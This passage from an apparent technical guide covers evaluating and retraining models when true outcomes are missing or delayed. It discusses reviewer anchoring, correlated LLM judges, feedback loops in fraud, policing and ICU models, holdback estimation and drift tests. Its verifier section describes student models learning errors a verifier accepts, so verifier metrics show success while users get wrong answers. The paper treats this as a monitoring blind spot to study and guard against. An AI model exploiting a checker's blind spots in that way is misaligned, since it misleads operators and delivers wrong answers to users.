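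The researchers then used the human labels to grade GPT-4. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. A company that built its test set from the assisted labels would have reported a much better model than one that used the unaided labels.

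Because the task was so subjective, it is hard to rule out that the workers accepted the suggestions because they were good. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that avoids this problem because the correct answers were known. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the AI product, so the results do not predict error rates with a real one, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

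Anchoring can be weaker than this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's output, and they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing that output. Blind review also has a weakness, because reviewers tire. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), one person who checked AI-made video advertisements without AI help marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20. The median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With AI findings on screen, the same reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. Some of those marks were probably mistaken, because reviewers as a group accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although its precision was only 46% on the cases with blind labels.

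The safest arrangement is to have reviewers record their verdicts before they see the model's answer, and to mix in cases with known answers to check that they are still paying attention. Suppose that 30 payments in a sample of 100 blocked payments were blocked wrongly. If the bank's investigators see the model's score first and overturn only half of those 30, they will report 15 wrongful blocks, and the model's blocks will appear to be 85% correct instead of 70%.

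Test sets can preserve this influence for years. If the bank used the incumbent's past decisions as the correct answers, the incumbent would score 100%. A perfect candidate would score only 99.4%, because it would disagree on the 600 payments in every 100,000 that the incumbent got wrong.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second language model's verdict is weaker evidence than an independent check, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different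 companies.

Using one model's answers as the key for grading other models distorts the grades. When Kim and colleagues did this, the key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had answered wrongly.

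A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Across three datasets, the panel never did meaningfully better than its best member.

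Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every judge that chose correctly look wrong. The researchers found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges, but a few bad labels would matter more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

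Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three models above. Effective size helps indicate how much to trust agreement among models, but a panel with a larger effective size can still be less accurate.

Statistical corrections cannot replace the missing ground truth. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the ground truth required by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how often judges fail together before relying on their agreement.

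### Learning from the verifier instead of the truth

A judge's mistakes do more damage when its verdicts also determine what a model learns. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, analyse a system that companies can use to save money. A cheap student model answers every query, and a verifier, usually a larger model, accepts or rejects each answer. Users receive the accepted answers, and a teacher model replaces the rejected ones. The system then trains the student on the replacements so that fewer of its answers will need replacing.

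Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and β the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then qβ is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If q is 20% and β is 30%, the student gets 200 of every 1,000 answers wrong and the verifier accepts 60 of those, which is 6% of all answers. Any mistakes by the teacher add to this.

Only rejected answers lead to training examples, and the system cannot tell the 60 accepted errors from correct answers. The student therefore learns from the verifier's verdicts, not from whether its answers are actually correct. Suppose training removes every error that the verifier can catch and changes nothing else. The student's error rate q falls from 20% to 6%, but β rises from 30% to 100%, and users still receive wrong answers 6% of the time. Every measure computed from the verifier's verdicts looks like success,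 because the verifier no longer rejects any wrong answers.

In practice, learning from the caught errors may fix some of the others. Rajput and colleagues define γ as the reduction in accepted errors for each unit of reduction in caught ones. The final share of wrong accepted answers is then qβ − γq(1 − β), using the starting values of q and β. With γ at 0.2, the 6% would fall to 3.2%. In their simulation, qβ began at 33% and the error rate for users settled at 25%, or at 30% when the system also trained the student on answers the verifier had accepted.

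The researchers then measured β on maths problems without showing the verifier the correct answers. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, β rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. Stronger students seem to make more convincing mistakes. On harder problems, replacing the verifier with the stronger GPT-4.1 cut β from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of answers although only 39% were wrong, so the system called the expensive teacher for nearly half of queries.

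When Rajput and colleagues ran the full training loop on real models, the verifier estimated the error rate for users at about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. An operator could therefore have learned little from the verifier's figures. A random sample of 300 delivered answers with true labels would have revealed the discrepancy, because it would contain about nine errors at a rate of 3% and about 42 at 14%. The experiment was a single training run, and training made the student worse, as it did with every teacher they tried. The result therefore does not confirm the predicted limit on improvement, which they demonstrated only in theory and simulation.

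Some researchers are more optimistic about imperfect verifiers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately added errors to the rewards while training a model to write code. When the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, the average reward on the tests peaked at 0.892. With both rates at 30%, it still reached 0.869. Even at 50%, where verdicts are no better than chance, it reached 0.781, so most of the score did not depend on the verifier. But the 30% setting kept roughly four-fifths of the 5% setting's advantage over the 50% setting.

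*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) explains why such results may not carry over. Random errors mostly slow training, whereas systematic ones can stop progress early or make performance collapse. An error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to produce that feature but cannot learn to trigger a random error. Mistakes that another language model accepts as correct are likely to be systematic.

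Rajput and colleagues also simulated two remedies. Using four verifiers with unrelated blind spots cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Real verifiers would probably help less because language models share many errors. Adding true answers for a random 40% of items to the training data cut the rate only to 22%, because most of those items were ones the verifier already judged well. Random checks are therefore an inefficient way to correct a model's blind spots, though a few hundred are enough to measure them.

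### Feedback that a model fails to use

Even accurate evidence does not guarantee improvement. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models under nearly ideal conditions. When a model got a problem wrong, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could make up to ten attempts. The researchers compared its final accuracy with an attainable score, the accuracy of a model that made full use of the feedback.

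The best models, versions of Claude 3.7 and Llama, still ended 15–25% below the attainable score on maths competition problems and 3–8% below it on graduate-level science questions. The exception was five-digit multiplication, on which the Claude models became almost perfect. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that Claude still got wrong on four sets of questions and found that between 62.8% and 100% of the failures came from not acting on clear and accurate feedback.

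Detailed feedback worked better than only telling the model that its answer was wrong. It raised one Llama model's final score on the competition problems by 26.7 percentage points, to 73.3%. Discarding answers the model had already tried also helped, but did not close the gap. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the topic as explanations and found no definite cause.

These models date from 2025, and the experiment tested corrections within a conversation, not retraining. Later work suggests that the problem depends on the model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models that reason at length before answering kept improving as they received the results of running their code, while others often stalled after one or two rounds. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a command after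 being shown that it had failed. They reproduced the failed command exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure, mainly because its text was now in their context.

An operator therefore has to check that the updated model has learned from the evidence. If the bank retrains its model on disputes about a new kind of fraud, it should keep some of those disputes out of the training data and test whether the new version catches them.

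### Choosing two sources that fail differently

Every source in the table has blind spots, so a sensible plan combines a main source with another that is likely to be right when the first is wrong. The bank could choose the two sources as follows.

1. **List the mistakes that matter.** For the bank, these are missed frauds and wrongful blocks.
2. **Write down what each source cannot reveal.** Disputes reveal missed frauds, but only after about 45 days, and they reveal no wrongful blocks.
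3. **Choose the main source.** It should be as close as possible to the real outcome, come from outside the model and arrive in time to be useful. Disputes are the best choice here despite the delay.
4. **Choose a second source to fill the largest gap.** The bank could phone the cardholders behind 100 randomly chosen blocked payments each day. It could also let a few such payments through as a holdback. Calls give an answer quickly, although a customer whom a scammer has coached may insist that a fraudulent payment is genuine.
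5. **Look for mistakes that both would miss.** A customer may never notice a small false charge on a payment that the model let through, so neither disputes nor calls about blocked payments would reveal it. Investigators could occasionally check a random sample of small payments.
6. **Measure the overlap where both sources can cover the same cases.** Suppose that, of 100 known errors, one source misses 30 and the other misses 20. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss about six, and the second source will catch 24 of the 30 that the first one missed. If both miss 18, it will catch only 12.
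7. **Keep some evidence from each source out of training, and decide in advance how to handle disagreement.** If disputes fall while calls reveal more wrongful blocks, the model may simply be blocking more payments.

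## When the model's decisions change its feedback

When a bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the customer would have disputed it. When a lender charges a risky applicant more interest, the extra cost can push the applicant into default. Both decisions affect the data the organisation later uses for retraining, the first by hiding an outcome and the second by changing the outcome itself.

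Selective labels arise when a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, blocking a payment can hide whether it was fraudulent, but doesn't change whether it was. In performative prediction, the prediction changes the outcome itself, usually because someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this concept. A fraud model can have both effects, because its blocks hide outcomes and also prompt criminals to change their methods.

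### Retraining on the payments that went through

Suppose the bank retrains its model on recent payments with settled outcomes, which are only those the incumbent let through. For each day, the training data contain 300 frauds among 99,000 payments, a fraud rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 1%. They omit the 700 frauds that the incumbent blocked.

Suppose those 700 share a pattern, such as a first purchase of gift cards late at night, and the incumbent blocks every payment that fits it. The new training data then contain no examples of the pattern, so the candidate isn't trained to block it. If the candidate lets all 700 through, the bank misses 1,000 frauds a day instead of 300. Disputes take about 45 days, so some 31,500 additional frauds go through before the first settled outcomes put the pattern back into the training data. The next model learns to block the pattern, which again removes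 the examples from later training data.

A test on the same kind of data would not reveal the problem. On the 99,000 payments with known outcomes, a candidate that blocks nothing makes 300 errors, the same number as the incumbent, which also let all of them through. On all 100,000 payments, the candidate makes 1,000 errors and the incumbent makes 600.

The bank could instead count every blocked payment as fraud, but those labels would come from the incumbent, so the candidate would learn to repeat the incumbent's 300 wrongful blocks a day. Data collected before the bank used a model avoid both errors, but they show only what fraud looked like then.

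### Patrols and the crimes they find

The best-known studies of selective labels concern predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they find, and the software uses these records to make its next forecast. An area without patrols may have as much crime but fewer records of it.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate that did not depend on policing. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area took drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

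The researchers then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells such software, to the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In another simulation, they assumed that targeting an area raised the number of crimes police observed there by 20%. The algorithm's forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the areas it was already targeting. No police force had used these forecasts, as The Markup (2021) noted, and the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%.

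*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day a police department draws a ball to decide where to send its only officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of each colour, so the department never learns that the areas are equal. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the department eventually sends the officer only to B, although patrols in proportion to crime would go there about 52% of the time.

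Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crimes, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. When the data came only from officers' discoveries, every patrol ended up in that area. When discoveries and reports had equal weight, their formula gives the area a long-run share of about 60% of patrols. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that they do not.

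In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of target areas from an algorithm or from a human analyst. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as common with the algorithm's maps, but more crimes also occurred in those areas, so arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

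The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulations, because its algorithm used crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police pursue at their own discretion. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a runaway loop, because both kinds of day added to the same crime records, so any distortion that built up there would have affected both. Lum had already answered a similar objection about reported crime in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG. She argued that reporting also varies between neighbourhoods, and that even representative data become unrepresentative once an algorithm directs the patrols.

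### Releasing a few blocked payments

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard crimes found in an area in proportion to how often police go there. If officers visit A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. This filter brought the simulated urn close to the correct shares. Forecasts from PredPol's algorithm remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of being seen makes the same correction without discarding data.

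At the bank, the chance of seeing the outcome of a blocked payment is zero, and no weight can correct for that. The bank therefore needs a holdback. Suppose it releases a random 2% of the payments its model would block, about 20 a day, and about 14 of those prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 50 that the model would block, so the estimated number of frauds among all the payments the model would block is 14 × 50, or 700 a day.

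In general, write πᵢ for the probability that the bank sees the outcome of payment i, and yᵢ for that outcome, with 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. The estimated total number of frauds is

T = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the payments whose outcomes the bank sees.

This is inverse-probability weighting, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A payment the model lets through has a πᵢ of 1 and counts once, while a released payment has a πᵢ of 0.02 and counts 50 times. The estimate for the day is therefore 300 + 700, or 1,000 frauds, which is correct.

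The bank can use the same weights for training and testing if it replaces yᵢ with a model's loss on the payment. Of the 20 released payments, 14 are frauds that the incumbent was right to block and six are honest payments that it was wrong to block. The incumbent's estimated number of errors is therefore 300 + 6 × 50 = 600, while the estimate for the candidate that blocks nothing is 300 + 14 × 50 = 1,000. This difference did not show up on the payments the incumbent had let through.

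The weights are valid only if the bank selects the payments at random and records the probability it used. If staff picked the 20 payments that looked safest and only six were fraudulent, the estimate would be 300 blocked frauds instead of 700.

Large weights also make the estimate unstable, because one more fraud in the sample raises it by 50. If the bank decides independently whether to release each payment, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all frauds. For the 700 blocked frauds, the variance is 700 × 49 = 34,300 and the standard deviation is about 185, so an estimate of 500 or 900 on a single day would not be unusual. The bank knows that the model flagged 1,000 payments, so it can instead multiply 1,000 by the share of released payments that were fraudulent. This reduces the standard deviation to about 100, and pooling several days reduces the relative error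 further. The bank can also cap the weights, but this introduces bias. With a cap of 20, the estimate would fall from 700 to 280. Large weights can also cause problems in training, where a single odd payment with a weight of 50 can pull the model towards a pattern that does not exist.

The holdback also costs money. It lets through 14 frauds a day that the model would have stopped, an increase of nearly 5% on the 300 the model already misses. At an average loss of €200, these cost about €1 million a year, partly offset by the six honest customers a day whose payments go through. The bank could cut the cost by releasing 5% of small payments and 0.5% of large ones, with weights of 20 and 200, but its estimates for large payments would then rest on very few cases. If it never released the largest payments, it would learn nothing about fraud among them.

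Even a well-run holdback shows only the fraud that occurs while the model is blocking most suspicious payments. If criminals have abandoned a method because it rarely works, the released payments will contain few examples of it. Those payments will not show how many criminals would return to the method if the bank stopped blocking it.

### When predictions change outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of models that change the cases they predict. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. The performative risk is

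PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case with its outcome. Changing the model now changes both its predictions and the cases on which to judge them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the cases that its deployment produces, so retraining on those cases returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the cases that its own deployment would produce.

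An adaptation of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and if its predictions had no effect, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. The lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so defaults rise by two percentage points for every 10 points by which a prediction exceeds 50%, and fall by two for every 10 points below 50%. The first model predicts 70% for the riskier group, and the higher interest raises defaults to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. Further retraining converges on a stable model that predicts 75%, which matches the outcome, and has a mean squared error of 0.1875.

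The optimal model predicts about 83% for the riskier group and 17% for the safer one. Actual default rates become about 77% and 23%, so both predictions are wrong by nearly seven points. Yet the mean squared error falls to 0.1833 because the outcomes have become easier to predict. The lender has improved its score by making risky borrowers more likely to default. The model is therefore optimal only for the chosen loss, and if the lender cares about causing defaults, its loss has to include the defaults it causes.

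Retraining converges if the cases respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this response by ε, the furthest that the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit. The slope of the loss must also change at a rate of at most β, and the loss must curve upwards by at least γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, each retraining cuts the distance to a fifth.

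If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a road will be jammed. When it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear, and when it predicts a clear road, they cause a jam. A model that retrains on the latest traffic reverses its forecast every time and is always wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes retraining with regularisation to prevent large jumps between versions. In this example, regularisation could stop the forecast from swinging between extremes, but no forecast would match the traffic it caused.

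*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online algorithm also converges to performative stability if its average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The result covers many algorithms, but it doesn't guarantee low performative risk.

When predictions have only a small effect, a stable model is close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change as a case changes. With stronger effects, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this happens when ε is between half the limit for convergence and the limit itself. An operator who sees that retraining no longer changes the model therefore can't tell from this whether another model would produce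 better outcomes. Finding out requires deploying a different model, at least on a small scale, or knowing how people would respond to it.

### Warnings that alter medical records

In hospitals, a prediction can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts, and either can mislead the next model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the first case using records of 31,269 intensive care stays. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust the prediction give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then appears to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

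The false alarm rate kept rising with each update, though more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment. With one type of model, a version not updated since 1997 ended up ranking patients more accurately than one updated every year, although annual updating had worked better without the feedback loop. Retraining only on the previous year's data, which earlier researchers had recommended for adapting to changes in hospital records, was among the worst methods.

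With another type of model, the damage did not show up in AUC, a common accuracy measure. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. It stayed stable because the updates hardly changed the order in which the model ranked patients, but the cutoff for an alarm moved, and the model raised false alarms for more survivors. Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a jump in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted, which would normally look like an improvement.

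Successful warnings make the records understate the risk. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of symptoms from which 40 would die, and the model's warnings lead to treatment that saves 20 of those 40. The records show a death rate of 20%, so a model retrained on them rates the pattern as half as dangerous. If doctors then treat new patients with this pattern less urgently, more of them will die.

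Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when clinicians act on a model's predictions and the model is retrained on the resulting data. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. After a single retraining, specificity fell by between 9% and 39%. One model can also distort another's training data, because preventing a complication may prevent a death. When the researchers trained a mortality model after the simulated hospitals had begun using a model for kidney injury, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. They found no updating method that worked in all the simulated settings.

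Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps patients. If treatment saved everyone a model flagged, every warning would look like a false alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also harm patients and still predict their outcomes well, while a decline in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping.

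Both clinical studies are simulations, so they show how these loops can arise but not how common they are. Adam and colleagues describe theirs as a worst-case analysis. Vaid and colleagues' results vary widely with factors that hospitals rarely know in advance, such as how often clinicians will act on a warning.

### When withholding a decision would be wrong

A hospital could set up a holdback by hiding the model's warnings for a random 2% of patients. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept randomised decisions, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. The risk to patients is a stronger objection. Withholding warnings in a trial may be acceptable while nobody knows whether they help, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they save lives.

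Staggered introduction avoids withholding a warning that the hospital could otherwise have provided. If a hospital can train only a few wards at a time, it can choose their order at random. The wards still waiting run the model and record its predictions without showing them to anyone. Suppose that, over the same months, 40 of 100 high-risk patients die in the waiting wards and 20 of 100 die in the wards that see the warnings. The difference estimates the warnings' effect, and the waiting wards supply training data that the warnings have not altered. Both uses of the waiting wards depend on doctors not bringing new habits with them when they move between wards, and a comparison of only a few wards can be badly off by chance. The comparison ends when the last ward starts using the model, so the evidence becomes outdated.

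Natural variation between decision-makers can provide evidence for longer. Suppose two of the bank's investigators review blocked payments and may release them, and a rota assigns each payment to one of them. Each reviews 1,000 payments. The strict investigator releases 50, of which five prove fraudulent, and the lenient one releases 150, of which 35 prove fraudulent. The lenient investigator's 100 additional releases include 30 frauds, which suggests a fraud rate of 30% among the borderline cases. The calculation assumes that the rota is unrelated to risk and that the lenient investigator would release everything the strict one would. It doesn't measure the fraud rate among the 850 payments in every 1,000 that neither would release, which is probably much higher. The same approach works for doctors who differ in how readily they act on a warning, if patients reach them more or less at random.

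A hospital can also retrain without the patients its model flagged. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this worked better than the other corrections they tried, but the original training data still supplied examples of patients who had died. At the bank, this method would again remove the 700 blocked frauds.

Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the warning. It can compare flagged patients whose doctors acted with similar patients whose doctors did not, weighting each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the decision their doctor made. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors act mainly on the patients who look sickest, and nobody records how they looked, treatment will seem less effective than it is. The method also fails for any group in which doctors always act,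 because that group has no untreated patients for comparison.

The hospital therefore needs to record which predictions clinicians saw and what they did in response. Vaid recommends tracking the patients whom predictions affect, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the research team also advises developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

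If there is no comparison group, the hospital can state its assumption about how well the treatment works and show how much its estimate of untreated risk depends on it. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients died after treatment. If treatment prevents half of deaths, 40 would have died without it. If it prevents only a quarter, about 27 would have. A model retrained on the unadjusted records learns a risk of 20%, which would be the untreated risk only if the treatment did nothing.

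## Detecting change before any labels arrive

The bank waits about 45 days for disputes, but it has each payment's inputs and the model's score within seconds. It can compare these with older ones to look for changes on the same day. The bank cannot tell from this comparison how accurate the model is now unless it makes an assumption about the kind of shift, but it can tell when and where to investigate.

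### Comparing one feature at a time

The simplest comparison takes one feature, such as the payment amount, and two samples, such as the payments from an ordinary day last year and those from today. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their cumulative distributions. For every amount x, let F_old(x) be the share of old payments of at most x and F_new(x) the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

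D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|, over all values of x.

If 62% of the old payments were for €50 or less and only 55% of today's are, D is at least 0.07. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when two samples from the same distribution would produce a D at least as large as the one observed no more than 5% of the time.

A bank with 50 features would run 50 of these tests. If the features are unrelated and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the bank would test each feature at the 0.1% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, but the tests miss more small changes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses the correction in one of its comparison methods.

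Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose foreign payments used to happen only at night and domestic ones only by day, and now it is the other way round. If half of all payments are foreign and half happen at night in both periods, neither feature has changed on its own. Hinder and colleagues point out that drift can consist entirely of such a change in correlation, which people can hardly notice without software.

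### Comparing all the features together

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is then

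MMD² = (average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old case is on average as similar to a new case as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. In the example above, with foreign and night coded as 1, domestic and day coded as 0, and σ set to 1, the old payments are all (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the new ones are all (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average similarity is 0.684 within each sample but 0.607 between them, so MMD² is about 0.15, even though the distribution of each feature on its own did not change.

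An operator can test whether chance could explain such a value by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random many times and recalculating the discrepancy for each split. This permutation test is slow on large samples. With 100,000 payments in each sample, each calculation involves about 20 billion pairs.

Tan and colleagues at American Express reduce the computation by working in batches. They divide the training data, a reference sample from the same period and the new data into equal numbers of batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With 250 batches of 400 payments, comparing two full samples takes only a 250th of the pairs, and the test doesn't require repeated random splits. However, smaller batches make the MMD less sensitive. In simulations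 with 100 features, it missed more changes in the features' averages and correlations when the batches were smaller.

A classifier can also test for drift. Hinder and colleagues define drift as a statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. The operator therefore trains a classifier to tell from a payment's inputs whether it is old or new, and tests it on payments not used in training. Before training, the operator has to remove inputs such as the date or a running transaction number, which would let the classifier reach almost 100% accuracy without detecting any useful change. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 10,000 test payments, half from each period, an accuracy above about 50.8% would be significant at the 5% level. The payments that the classifier most confidently labels "new" also show where the change is.

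*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an early comparison of methods for detecting shift without labels, tested them on image data with many kinds and sizes of shift. The best approach overall used a pre-trained classifier to reduce each image to a few numbers, then ran two-sample tests on those numbers rather than on the images themselves.

### Estimating the new fraud rate from the number of blocks

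A model's outputs can also show how common each outcome has become, provided that the change is a label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. It starts from the confusion matrix C, which engineers calculate from past cases with known outcomes. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of those cases that the model put in class i and that truly belonged to class j. Let μᵢ be the share of new cases that the model puts in class i, and wⱼ the new frequency of class j divided by its old frequency. Under label shift,

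C w = μ, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ.

In the earlier example, the bank's model blocked 1,697 of 100,000 payments instead of the usual 1,000. The two equations are

0.007 × w_fraud + 0.003 × w_honest = 0.01697
0.003 × w_fraud + 0.987 × w_honest = 0.98303.

The solution is w_fraud = 2 and w_honest = 0.99, which correctly shows that fraud has doubled. Random variation in one day's blocks makes the estimated number of frauds uncertain by about 115 either way.

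Besides label shift, the method requires a model whose predictions are distributed differently for the two classes, because otherwise C has no inverse. The bank also needs the true outcomes of some blocked payments to estimate C, and a holdback can supply them.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the change is not a label shift. Suppose fraud stays the same, but a popular new shop makes honest payments look more suspicious, so the model blocks 600 of them instead of 300. Total blocks rise to 1,300, and the formula counts the extra blocks as fraud, giving about 1,430 frauds instead of 1,000. Suppose instead that 1,000 additional frauds look like ordinary payments and the model lets them through. The number of blocks hardly changes, so the estimate stays near 1,000 when the true figure is 2,000.

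### When a significant difference is harmless

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter. For samples of n and m cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

The threshold is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 payments on each of two days, and about 0.6 points with 100,000 on each. At the larger size, if a supermarket's evening discount moves 1% of all payments from the afternoon to the evening, the test on time of day raises an alarm, even if the model handles afternoon and evening payments equally well. Correcting for 50 features raises the threshold only to about 0.9 points, so the test still raises the alarm.

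The same test can miss a harmful change. Suppose fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of payments, so the bank misses twice as many frauds. Fraudulent payments have replaced only 1% of the total. If the cumulative distributions of payment amounts for fraudulent and honest payments are never more than 50 percentage points apart, the distribution for all payments moves by at most half a percentage point, which the test will often miss.

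*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues. Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in the study was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in practice.

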